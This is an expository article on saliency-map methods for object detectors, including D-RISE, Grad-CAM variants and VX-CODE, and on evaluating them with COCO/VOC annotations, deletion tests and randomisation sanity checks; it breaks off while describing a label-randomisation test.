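# Saliency maps for object detectors, and what tests on benchmark datasets can show

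## Detectors, benchmark datasets and saliency maps

An object detector is a program that finds objects of known kinds in an image and marks where each one is. It returns a list of detections, each with a rectangular box, a class label such as "dog" or "bicycle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras use detectors. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, and people can't work out why a network produced a particular box by reading its weights.

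A saliency map scores each pixel by how much it mattered to one output of the model. People usually view the map as a heat map over the photograph. Researchers have published many ways of making these maps, but checking whether a map is right is harder, largely because of what the standard datasets contain and omit.

### What a detector outputs

Most detectors first produce a large number of candidate boxes, then reduce them to the short list of detections that a user sees. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, write each candidate as a vector with three parts, d = [L, O, P]. L holds the coordinates of the box's corners. O is an objectness score, the probability that the box contains an object of any class. P is a list of probabilities, one for each class the detector knows. Some detectors, such as YOLOv3, compute an objectness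 score; for others, such as Faster R-CNN, the vector omits that term.

Two filters then reduce the number of candidates. A confidence threshold discards those with low scores. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where several boxes of one class overlap heavily. A single dog may produce dozens of candidates, ideally reduced to one by these filters.

Detectors differ in how they arrive at the candidates:

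- Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that are likely to contain something, then classify each region and refine its box.
- One-stage detectors skip the proposals. In the original YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, each cell of a coarse grid directly predicts a fixed number of boxes, a class label and a confidence score.
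- Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR, predict a fixed-size set of boxes directly, and according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) they need neither region proposals nor non-maximum suppression.

The distinctions between detector types have since become less clear. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced YOLO26, a one-stage family that also runs without non-maximum suppression. A detector's design matters for saliency because some saliency methods use the network's internal layers, and a method built for one architecture may not work on another.

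### Scoring detections against annotations

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with annotations, the boxes and labels that people gave the same images. They usually measure how well two boxes agree by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

If an annotated box measures 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. If the predicted box is also 20 pixels too low, the shared area falls to 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels, the combined area grows to 13,600, and the IoU drops to about 0.47.

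That second shift, though it looks minor, can turn a correct detection into an error. In the PASCAL VOC benchmark, a detection counts as correct only if its IoU with an annotated object of the same class exceeds 0.5. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues explain that they set this threshold low because the annotated boxes are inexact. For example, it is partly a matter of opinion where to draw the box around a person with arms and legs spread.

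The standard accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), is calculated from these matches. Suppose the test images contain four annotated dogs and a detector returns four dog boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first, second and fourth boxes are right and the third is wrong. After the top two boxes, precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) is 1, and recall (the share of annotated dogs found so far) is 0.5. After all four, precision and recall are both 0.75, because one box is wrong and one dog has been missed.

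Average precision (AP) summarizes that sequence in one number. Under the 2007 PASCAL VOC rules, it is the mean of eleven values, one for each recall level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each value is the best precision the detector achieves at that recall or higher. For the dogs, the values are 1 at the six levels up to 0.5, then 0.75 at 0.6 and 0.7, then 0 at the last three, so AP is 7.5/11, or about 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

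Duplicate detections lower the score, since five boxes on the same dog count as one correct detection and four false ones. A good box around a dog that no annotator marked generally counts as an error too, so mAP measures agreement with the annotations, which is close to correctness but not identical to it.

COCO, the other main benchmark, is stricter about where the box goes. Its evaluation code, in the copy that Tencent Cloud hosts, uses ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages over them for the headline score. The largest model tested on COCO in *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores 77.3 at a threshold of 0.5, 64.7 at 0.75, and 59.4 on the average of all ten, so an mAP of 59 does not mean that the detector finds 59% of the objects.

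### COCO and PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC began in 2005 as an annual competition with four classes, and had twenty by 2007: people, six animals, seven kinds of vehicle and six household objects. The images are ordinary photographs from Flickr. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) reports that the 2007 edition has 9,963 images with 24,640 annotated objects. The University of Waikato lists 11,530 training and validation images with 27,450 objects for the 2012 edition.

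COCO stands for Common Objects in Context. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) chose 91 object categories that a four-year-old would recognise and released annotations for 80 of them. The release has 123,287 images with public annotations, 82,783 for training and 40,504 for validation. Crowd workers traced an outline around each object, and the bounding boxes are derived from these outlines. A later section covers errors in the outlines.

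COCO (Common Objects in Context) was designed to show objects in their usual surroundings. An image search for "dog" tends to return large, centred dogs, so the team searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned more cluttered scenes. The average COCO image contains 7.7 annotated objects from 3.5 categories. Only 10% of COCO images contain a single category, against more than 60% in PASCAL VOC. A detector trained on COCO therefore has many chances to learn which objects appear together, and to use one as evidence for another.

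Much of that surrounding evidence has no label. Lin and colleagues annotated only "things", which are countable objects, and left out "stuff" such as sky, street and grass. They also dropped eleven planned categories from the release, including windows, doors, mirrors, street signs and shoes. A detector may use a snowy slope as a clue that long thin objects are skis, but the original COCO annotations don't label the snow.

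These two datasets come first in Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad's list of datasets used in studies of detector explanations. COCO is also still the standard benchmark for detectors themselves, and Feng and colleagues use it to compare four current model families, including YOLO26. So a typical saliency study takes a detector trained on one of these datasets, makes maps for its detections on images from the same dataset, and scores the maps using that dataset's annotations.

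### What a saliency map claims

A saliency map for an object detector is made for a single detection. Petsiuk and colleagues define it as a grid with one value per pixel, showing how much that pixel influenced the model to predict that box with that label. Some methods calculate these values from signals inside the network, and others cover parts of the image and record how the output changes.

A saliency map is useful even though a detector already draws a box around each object it finds, because the box shows where the object is and the evidence for the detection may lie elsewhere. In the maps that Petsiuk and colleagues made for detectors trained on COCO, ski poles mattered to a detection of skis, and a tap mattered to a detection of a sink although it lay outside the sink's box. Importance also varied within the boxes. A cat's face mattered more than its body, and the Apple logo stood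 out in a detection of a laptop.

A saliency map ranks pixels but does not identify what the model picked up from them. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, give the example of a highlighted patch that might mean "bird beak" to the model or merely "bright area". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that heat maps in general also rest on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. A detector that responds to a wheel only when there is a handlebar above it breaks that assumption, so no single score for the wheel's pixels fully describes the wheel's role.

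### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a detector reports skis, and the saliency map for that detection highlights the ski poles. The map's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used, in this case whether the detection depended on the poles. Its plausibility is whether a person would have expected the poles to be highlighted. Whether the box contains skis is a question about the detector, not the map.

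Any combination of answers is possible. If the map is faithful, the detector relies on the poles and may fail on a rack of poles in a shop, even though its detection in this photograph is correct. If the map is unfaithful, the detector may be relying on the skis, and the fault lies with the method that made the map. The map highlights the poles in both cases, so a viewer can't tell from the map alone which is true.

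Jacovi and Goldberg, who wrote about language models, are the usual source for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. They illustrate it with an imaginary explanation system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also separates plausibility from correctness, since an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction was right.

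In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found that saliency maps that look similar can differ in faithfulness, though they tested a classifier of breast MRI scans rather than a detector. Most of the methods they compared for explaining a particular class highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, so they looked about equally good. They then removed image patches in the order each map ranked them and tracked the model's confidence. A lower average confidence means the patches the map ranked highly mattered more to the model. Averaged over the three diagnostic classes, the scores ranged from 0.336 for the best methods to about 0.447 for the worst, compared with 0.512 for patches removed in random order. The classifier was only 57% accurate, but this doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a faithful map should show what the model used even when the model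 is poor.

*There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that plausibility should take precedence over faithfulness because people read the maps, and it scores maps by how closely they match where human viewers fix their eyes. That is reasonable for some purposes, such as making a display that users find easy to follow. But the paper also holds that plausibility scores give insight into the model's decision-making, which is much harder to accept. Viewers shown a skier may well look at the skis. If the detector used the poles instead, a score based on gaze would still reward a map that wrongly highlights the skis.

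### No dataset contains the correct map

People can score a detector because they can look at a photograph and say where the dog is. They have no equivalent way to check a saliency map. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can annotate what a model based its output on, because that happens inside the model and may involve pixels well away from the marked object. COCO's annotations show which pixels belong to a pair of skis, but they cannot show which pixels a particular detector used to find the skis, since two detectors with the same output may have used different ones.

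More or better annotation would not show whether a saliency map is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Annotators can only mark what they think the model should have used, so a score based on their annotations measures plausibility. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that such a score can mislead in both directions. A map may score well for highlighting the object when the model used the surroundings, or score poorly for correctly highlighting the surroundings, because they fall outside the box.

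Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, usually several at once. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), a study of maps for detectors, reports four of the common scores side by side. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics in use counts as an absolute standard. The main kinds of test are these:

- Randomisation tests replace the model's learned weights or its training labels with random ones and check whether the map changes.
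- Deletion and insertion scores measure how fast a detection fades, or returns, as experimenters remove or restore the pixels that the map ranks highest.
- The pointing game checks whether the map's highest pixel falls inside the annotated object, and the energy pointing game measures how much of the map's total saliency falls inside the annotated box.
- Planted cues are artificial marks that experimenters add to training images, so that they know in advance one thing the detector has learned to use.
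- Background experiments keep the object and change what surrounds it, to find out how far the detection depends on context.
- Studies with human judges ask people which maps they prefer or trust, or whether a map helps them predict what the detector will do.

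## How a map is computed for a single detection

Researchers developed most saliency methods for image classifiers, which return one list of class probabilities for a whole photograph. To explain the answer "dog", a method works out how each pixel affected one number, the probability of "dog". As Petsiuk and colleagues point out, a detector returns many candidates at once, and each has a position to explain as well as a class. The candidates also change when the image changes, so if an experimenter covers part of the photograph and runs the detector again, it isn't obvious which new candidate to compare with the original detection.

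The box's position needs a separate explanation from its class because the two can depend on different parts of the image. A dog's face may be enough to identify the class, while the right-hand edge of the box depends on where the tail ends. A map for the class score alone could leave out the tail, even though a box drawn without it might be too narrow to count as correct.

### Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel's value changes. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every pixel, and the sizes of the rates make up the simplest saliency map. Such maps are noisy, and they show only the effects of tiny changes. If a detector is already almost certain about a dog, small changes to the face may hardly affect the score, even though covering the face would make the detector miss the dog.

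Several refinements are in common use:

- Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network's ReLU units, which are units that output zero for any negative input. This makes the map less noisy.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradients over a series of images that runs from a blank image to the photograph. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and its value in the blank image. This takes account of larger changes.
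- SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the photograph, makes a map for each copy with another gradient method, and averages the maps.

These methods all differentiate a single number, so applying them to a detector requires choosing a number from the detection. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) makes five maps for each detection, one for the class and one for each edge of the box. For the class, it uses the logit, the raw score from which the network computes the probability. For the box, it first converts the network's output into image coordinates, because detectors usually predict a box as offsets from a reference position.

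The maps for the edges were only sometimes easy to interpret. With the detector EfficientDet-D0, some lined up with the matching side of the box, but with Faster R-CNN, they had a sharp checkerboard pattern. Padmanabhan and colleagues also trained versions of another detector, SSD, to find marine debris, each with a different backbone (the part of the network that extracts visual features). When the VGG16 version detected a chain, its top-edge map highlighted the upper half of the box and its bottom-edge map highlighted the lower half. The other versions showed no such match. The detectors may depend on different pixels, but a checkerboard over a photograph of a cat more likely comes from the network's structure than from the photograph.

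### Class activation maps

In a convolutional network, each intermediate layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, and each feature map records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. A class activation map is a weighted sum of these grids, enlarged to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, computes the gradient of the class score at every cell of a feature map and uses the average as that feature map's weight:

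weight of feature map k = average over all cells of ∂S/∂Aₖ

saliency map = ReLU(sum over k of weightₖ × Aₖ)

Here S is the class score, Aₖ is the k-th feature map, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all cells of a feature map, which discards the information about position that a detector's output depends on. Suppose a photograph shows two people, and a feature map with four cells has the value 1 at each person and 0 in the other two cells. The score for the left person depends only on that person's cell, where the gradient is 4. The gradient is 0 in the other three cells, so the average is 1 and Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 1. The resulting map highlights both people equally, although the person on the right had no effect on the detection.

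Petsiuk and colleagues found an extreme form of this problem in YOLOv3, where one feature map holds the scores of many detections. Grad-CAM amounts to displaying that whole feature map, so a saliency map meant to explain the detection of the leftmost person in a group highlights every similar object in the picture.

*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) solves the problem by giving every cell its own weight. In the example above, the weights would be 4 for the left person's cell and 0 for the right person's, so the map would highlight only the left person. Because cell-by-cell gradients are noisy, ODAM first smooths them over an area that depends on the size of the predicted object. It can compute a map for any number in the detection, including a box coordinate. In the examples Zhao and Chan inspected, maps for the class concentrated on the middle of the object, while maps for the coordinates followed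 its extent.

Some saliency still falls on neighbouring objects in crowded scenes. Zhao and Chan reduce this by training the detector with two added penalties. One applies when candidates on the same object have different maps, and the other when candidates on different objects have similar maps. This training changes the detector, so the maps no longer describe the original one. Zhao and Chan also note a trade-off, since a map that separates objects perfectly can't show that the detector used anything outside the object.

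*G-CAME* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) keeps Grad-CAM's averaged weights but restricts the map to the area around the detected object. In YOLOX, a one-stage detector, the gradient of the detection's class score is nonzero at only one cell of the final feature map, and G-CAME takes that cell as the object's centre. It then multiplies every weighted feature map by a Gaussian mask, which equals 1 at the centre and falls smoothly towards 0 further away. In Faster R-CNN the gradient is nonzero at several cells, so G-CAME centres the mask on the cell with the highest gradient.

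The mask produces a compact map even if the detector also used pixels far from the centre. If a tap outside the box helped the detector find a sink, the mask would fade out the tap. *Det-LIME* (2026), a method for detections of marine mammals, makes a similar assumption by giving more weight to pixels near the centre of the box. ODAM does not, because a distant cell keeps its saliency if its gradient is large.

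Transformer detectors provide another internal signal, their attention weights. DETR builds each detection from a "query", a list of numbers that it updates with information from the image, using one attention weight for each position. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) turns these weights into a saliency map without gradients or masking. It picks the query that best matches the detection in class and position, collects the query's weights from all six layers that refine it, and combines them to favour positions with consistently high weights.

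This is very fast, but an attention weight measures how much a query drew from a position, not how much the detection would change without that position's information. By that stage, DETR has mixed information between positions, so a high weight at one position may reflect pixels elsewhere. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found attention to be an unreliable guide to which inputs matter.

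### D-RISE: hiding random parts of the image

D-RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives credit to whatever was visible when the detection survived. The steps are these:

1. Write the detection as a target, with its box, its class and an objectness of 1.
2. Make several thousand random masks. Each begins as a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, in which every cell has a 50% chance of being visible. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then crop it at a random offset so that the cell boundaries fall in different places each time.
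3. Multiply the image by each mask and run the detector on the result.
4. Score how similar each candidate is to the target, and use the highest score as the mask's weight.
5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add up the results. The sum is the saliency map.

The similarity score in step 4 is the product of three numbers: the IoU of the candidate's box with the target's box, the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, and the candidate's objectness. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists of probabilities have the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. D-RISE omits objectness for detectors that don't produce it, such as Faster R-CNN. A candidate with an IoU of 0.8, a cosine similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7 scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504.

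Because the score is a product, one low value makes the whole score low. Suppose the same masked image also yields a candidate with an IoU of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9, but a cosine similarity of only 0.1 because its highest class probability is for "cat" when the target is a dog. That candidate scores about 0.09, so the mask's weight is 0.504, the score of the better match.

Taking the maximum selects a candidate to compare with the target, but that candidate may belong to a different object. Nguyen and colleagues show two small traffic lights for which D-RISE produces nearly identical maps. They suspect that the coarse grid is the cause, since one cell may cover both lights, but a much finer grid can stop the detector from finding anything. Zhao and Chan also found that D-RISE did badly on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes whose only class is "person". If each list of class probabilities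 has one entry, the cosine similarity is always 1, which leaves little besides box overlap to distinguish one person from another.

### What the weighted sum measures

A small example shows how to read the sum in step 5. Suppose an image has only two regions, A and B, and D-RISE uses each of the four possible masks once:

| Visible regions | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.8 |
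| B only | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 |

The raw sum for A adds the scores of the masks that leave A visible, 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. For B it is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. On the raw map, B therefore looks more than half as important as A, but it has little effect on the detection. Hiding B lowers the average score by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, while hiding A lowers it by 0.8, from 0.85 to 0.05.

Raw sums exaggerate B's importance because a region gets credit whenever it is visible. Even a region with no effect would get half of the total score, since it is visible half of the time. The total here is 1.8, and subtracting half of it (0.9) from each raw sum leaves 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, which are the true average effects. With more masks, the corrected sums are proportional to the average effects. The supplementary material for *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma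 and colleagues, 2020) defines a pixel's saliency directly as this difference between the average score with the pixel visible and the average with it hidden.

The published D-RISE formula is the raw sum. Subtracting the same amount from every pixel would not change the pixels' ranking, so it would not affect tests that use only the ranking. It does affect measures of how the saliency is distributed, such as the energy pointing game. In the example, A has 63% of the saliency before the correction and 89% after it.

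In practice, the masks are a random sample, which adds noise to the map. Out of 5,000 masks, one irrelevant pixel may be visible in 2,450 and another in 2,550, and the second will look more important only because it was visible more often. Finer grids need more masks to average out this noise. Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks for most of their maps, and the maps made with a 30-by-30 grid were more speckled than those made with a 16-by-16 grid.

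The map therefore depends on settings that someone has to choose. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) lists three that affect RISE, the classifier method on which D-RISE builds: the number of masks, the chance that a cell stays visible, and the resolution of the grid. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) argues that D-RISE works well only with settings tuned to the individual object, and proposes D-CLOSE, which uses one set of settings for objects of all sizes. Petsiuk and colleagues chose their settings for D-RISE by balancing computing time against how good the maps looked. Judging maps by their appearance favours plausible ones, which are not necessarily faithful.

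### Maps for objects the detector missed

The target in step 1 can be any box and class, including one the detector did not find. The map then shows which regions raise the score of the best match. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that the detector had missed, and the map highlighted the straps. They concluded that the detector treated straps as evidence of a backpack. In their view, such failures probably occur at a later stage, such as non-maximum suppression. A map with no clear region would instead suggest that the detector had never learned the relevant features.

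That conclusion requires the similarity scores as well as the map. A heat map scaled to its own range will highlight the straps whether showing them raises the best score from 0.01 to 0.03 or from 0.1 to 0.6, but the detector came close to finding the backpack only in the second case.

The same technique helps explain faulty detections. Petsiuk and colleagues made one map for the detector's answer and another for the annotation, then subtracted one from the other. For an umbrella with an oversized box, the difference highlighted the handle, which had made the detector extend the box. When the detector labelled a television as a microwave, they traced the error to the surroundings.

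They also state that gradient methods cannot explain a missed object, because there is no detection to start from, but this claim is too strong. A detector such as SSD scores a fixed set of candidate boxes and filters them afterwards, so the scores of rejected boxes still exist. Padmanabhan and colleagues used one of these boxes to follow the map for a chain through training, including early stages when the detector reported nothing. But they needed the fully trained detector to identify the right candidate, whereas D-RISE needs only a box and a class.

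### Patches that matter together

Gradients, activation maps and D-RISE all give each region its own score, which can hide how regions work together. Suppose a wheel or a handlebar alone gives a bicycle detection a similarity of 0.1, and the two together give 0.9. The average effect of each part is 0.45, the same as if each gave 0.45 alone and the two added up to 0.9. D-RISE gives the same map in both cases, although the detector depends on the combination only in the first.

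Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, address this with a method called VX-CODE, which they revised in 2026. It divides the image into a grid of patches and rebuilds the detection from nothing:

1. Start with a blank image.
2. Add one patch, run the detector, and record the similarity to the original detection, using the D-RISE score without objectness. Do this for every patch separately.
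3. Keep the patch with the highest score.
4. Test each remaining patch together with those already in place, keep the best, and continue until no patches are left.

This is a greedy search: it takes the best option at each step and never undoes a choice. Once the wheel is in place, adding the handlebar raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, so the search adds it next. Another patch of the same wheel may add almost nothing to the score and come much later, even if it would have scored well alone.

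For a surfboard detected by DETR, the search picked out both the board and the sea around it. Yamauchi and colleagues also run the search in reverse, starting from the full photograph and removing the patch whose loss lowers the score most. For the same surfboard, the reverse search highlighted only the board. The two results are compatible because the sea may help the detector recognise a board from a few patches, yet make little difference while the whole board is visible. Which pixels count as important depends on whether the map is meant to show what is sufficient for the detection or what is necessary for it.

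The greedy search can start badly, because one patch in an otherwise blank image often changes the score very little. For a mug, adding single patches failed to pick out the rim and handle, while adding two or three at a time found them early. But testing combinations takes many more runs of the detector, and still doesn't guarantee the best order. For large objects the grid has 64 patches, so a full search by single patches takes 2,080 runs, while just the first step of a search by pairs takes 2,016. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore test pairs only among the 30 most promising patches, and switch to single patches after placing a tenth of the total. For pairs, these shortcuts cut the average time per detection from 768 to 96 seconds, with little change in their test scores.

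VX-CODE then converts the order into a heat map. The first patch gets a value of 1, and each later patch gets 1 minus the score just before it was added. If the first patch brings the score to 0.6, the second gets 0.4, whether it raises the score to 0.61 or to 0.95. A patch's colour therefore shows how high the score already was when the patch was added, not how much the patch raised it.

The search can also be used to explain the box and the class separately. When Yamauchi and colleagues gave almost all the weight to the box, patches near the front and rear of a surfboard came first. With almost all the weight on the class, the rear of the board and the sea came first. For an apple, the class-weighted version of the reverse search also highlighted other apples in the picture, because candidates on those apples kept the score high. Without the box term, the map has much the same fault as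 Grad-CAM's maps for YOLOv3.

### Running times

ODAM, G-CAME and EIVE need at most a few passes through the network for each map, while masking and patch searches need hundreds or thousands. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also need repeated passes, because they average gradients over many versions of the image.

| Method | Detector | Graphics card | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
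| ODAM | FCOS | RTX 3090 | about 2 milliseconds per detection | Zhao and Chan |
| D-RISE, 5,000 masks | FCOS | RTX 3090 | about 3 minutes per image | Zhao and Chan |
| G-CAME | YOLOX-l | Tesla P100 | 0.435 seconds per detection | Nguyen and colleagues |
| D-RISE, 4,000 masks | YOLOX-l | Tesla P100 | 252 seconds | Nguyen and colleagues |
| D-RISE, 5,000 masks | YOLOv3 | Tesla V100 | 70 seconds per image | Petsiuk and colleagues |
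| D-RISE, 5,000 masks | Faster R-CNN | Tesla V100 | 170 seconds per image | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| EIVE | DETR | RTX 3090 | 0.044 seconds per detection | Xiang and colleagues |
| ODAM | DETR | RTX 3090 | 0.17 seconds per detection | Xiang and colleagues |
| D-RISE, 2,000 masks | DETR | RTX 3090 | 18 seconds per detection | Xiang and colleagues |
| VX-CODE, pairs of patches | DETR | RTX A6000 | 96 seconds per detection | Yamauchi and colleagues |

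Comparisons of running time are safest within one study. The two times for ODAM differ by a factor of more than 80 on the same model of graphics card, though the researchers used different detectors and took the gradients from different layers.

D-RISE uses the same masked images for every detection in an image, so its time per image covers all of them, while VX-CODE runs a new search for each detection. *PhaseWin* (2026) describes a faster alternative to greedy search that cuts the average number of model runs on COCO from 10,100 to about 2,160.

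Speed also determines how much testing is practical. Petsiuk and colleagues scored D-RISE on all of YOLOv3's detections in COCO's 2017 validation set, which has 5,000 images. At 70 seconds an image, this takes one graphics card about four days. Yamauchi and colleagues instead sampled 1,000 detections for their main comparison and 50 to measure the effect of their shortcuts.

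## Tests that randomise the model or its training labels

A neural network's weights hold what it learned in training. If they are replaced with random numbers, a detector can no longer tell a dog from a bicycle, so a saliency map that showed what the detector had learned ought to change too. A map that stays the same must have come from something else, such as the photograph itself. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests for image classifiers on this reasoning, and other researchers later applied them to detectors.

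### The two tests

In the weight test, the experimenter makes a map with the trained network, randomises the weights, and makes the map again for the same photograph. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, and made a new map at each stage. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in all the others. Their main network was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They used smaller networks for two simpler datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

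They compared the maps with several measures. Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. HOG similarity compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

In the label test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled "7", and trains a new network on the shuffled data. The network can fit such data only by memorising it. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. If a saliency method gives the same maps for these networks as for networks trained on the correct labels, its maps cannot explain how images relate to labels.

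Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a 2023 survey, calls the test "extremely time-consuming", because a network takes a long time to fit random labels and needs its own training settings.

### Why an edge detector is the warning example

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided-backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, their maps hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. In the label test, the guided-backpropagation maps changed but still highlighted most of the digit.

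The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high if they ignored the signs of the values. If they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they began randomising. Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the measure, since on Inception v3 its structural similarity (SSIM) stayed close to that of guided backpropagation.

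An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. On a photograph of a dog, it would pick out the ears, eyes and muzzle. A viewer who expects a classifier to use those features could easily mistake the edge detector's output for an explanation.

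To show why edges appear, they analysed a network with a single layer. It slides a 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, passes each result through a ReLU unit, and adds up the outputs. The gradient of the total at pixel (i, j) is:

gradient at (i, j) = sum over k and l of a(i+k, j+l) × w(k, l)

Here k and l run from −1 to 1, w holds the filter's nine weights, and a is 1 where a ReLU unit is active and 0 where it is not. In a patch of clear sky, all nine units receive the same input, so they are all active or all inactive, and every pixel has the same gradient. At the edge of a roof, some units are active and others are not, so the gradient can differ from that of nearby pixels. The roofline can therefore appear in the map even if the weights are random.

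The final multiplication in integrated gradients is another source of image structure, because it gives a pixel that matches the blank image a score of zero whatever the weights are. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that this multiplication carries the image's patterns into the map and makes maps similar regardless of the weights.

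### The tests applied to detectors

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested three detectors trained on COCO: Faster R-CNN (mAP 54.4 at an IoU threshold of 0.5), SSD512 (46.5) and EfficientDet-D0 (53.0). The four saliency methods were guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a SmoothGrad version of each. As in DExT, the team made separate maps for the class and for the edges of the box.

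The weight test randomised 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of the weight variables, starting with the last layers. It used 15 images drawn at random from COCO's 2017 test set. The test needs no annotations, so labelling errors cannot affect it, though the choice of images can.

Padmanabhan and colleagues judged by eye how the maps from the fully randomised detectors behaved. They used six criteria:

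- The map does not look like the output of an edge detector.
- It does not highlight only the detected object.
- It highlights more than one object.
- Its texture differs from that of the trained detector's map.
- It has no artefacts, such as checkerboards or sharp parallel lines.
- Its range of values, before any rescaling, differs from that of the trained detector's map.

Each criterion adds 1 to the score if the map meets it and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. Meeting at least one criterion adds a further 1 and counts as passing, so the highest possible score is 7. The scores reflect the most common pattern over 15 detections:

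| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 5 means the maps missed one criterion, and a score of 1 means they missed three. SSD's maps lost marks for looking like edge detection, and all of Faster R-CNN's maps lost marks for artefacts. With guided backpropagation, the randomised Faster R-CNN's maps also kept their texture and did not spread to other objects.

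The team also measured how similar the class maps were before and after randomising, using SSIM. For two maps A and B, the SSIM of a patch is:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

μ_A and μ_B are the average values in the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The covariance is high if the two maps are bright and dark in the same places.

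SSIM understated how much complete randomisation changed the guided backpropagation maps for Faster R-CNN. The maps from before and after randomisation both contained a checkerboard pattern. Its centre had moved across the image, but the repeated squares still matched well enough to keep the score relatively high.

Checkerboard patterns can arise from the way a network samples an image. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once. Gradients reach the twice-covered pixels by more routes, whatever the weights are. A checkerboard that survives randomisation may therefore show the gradients accurately, but it gives no information about what the detector learned from COCO.

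Retraining a detector on COCO with shuffled labels would have taken too long, so the team ran the label test on a smaller dataset of sonar images of marine debris. They trained one SSD detector with the true annotations and another with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates. They stopped training the second detector when its mAP on the training images reached 80%.

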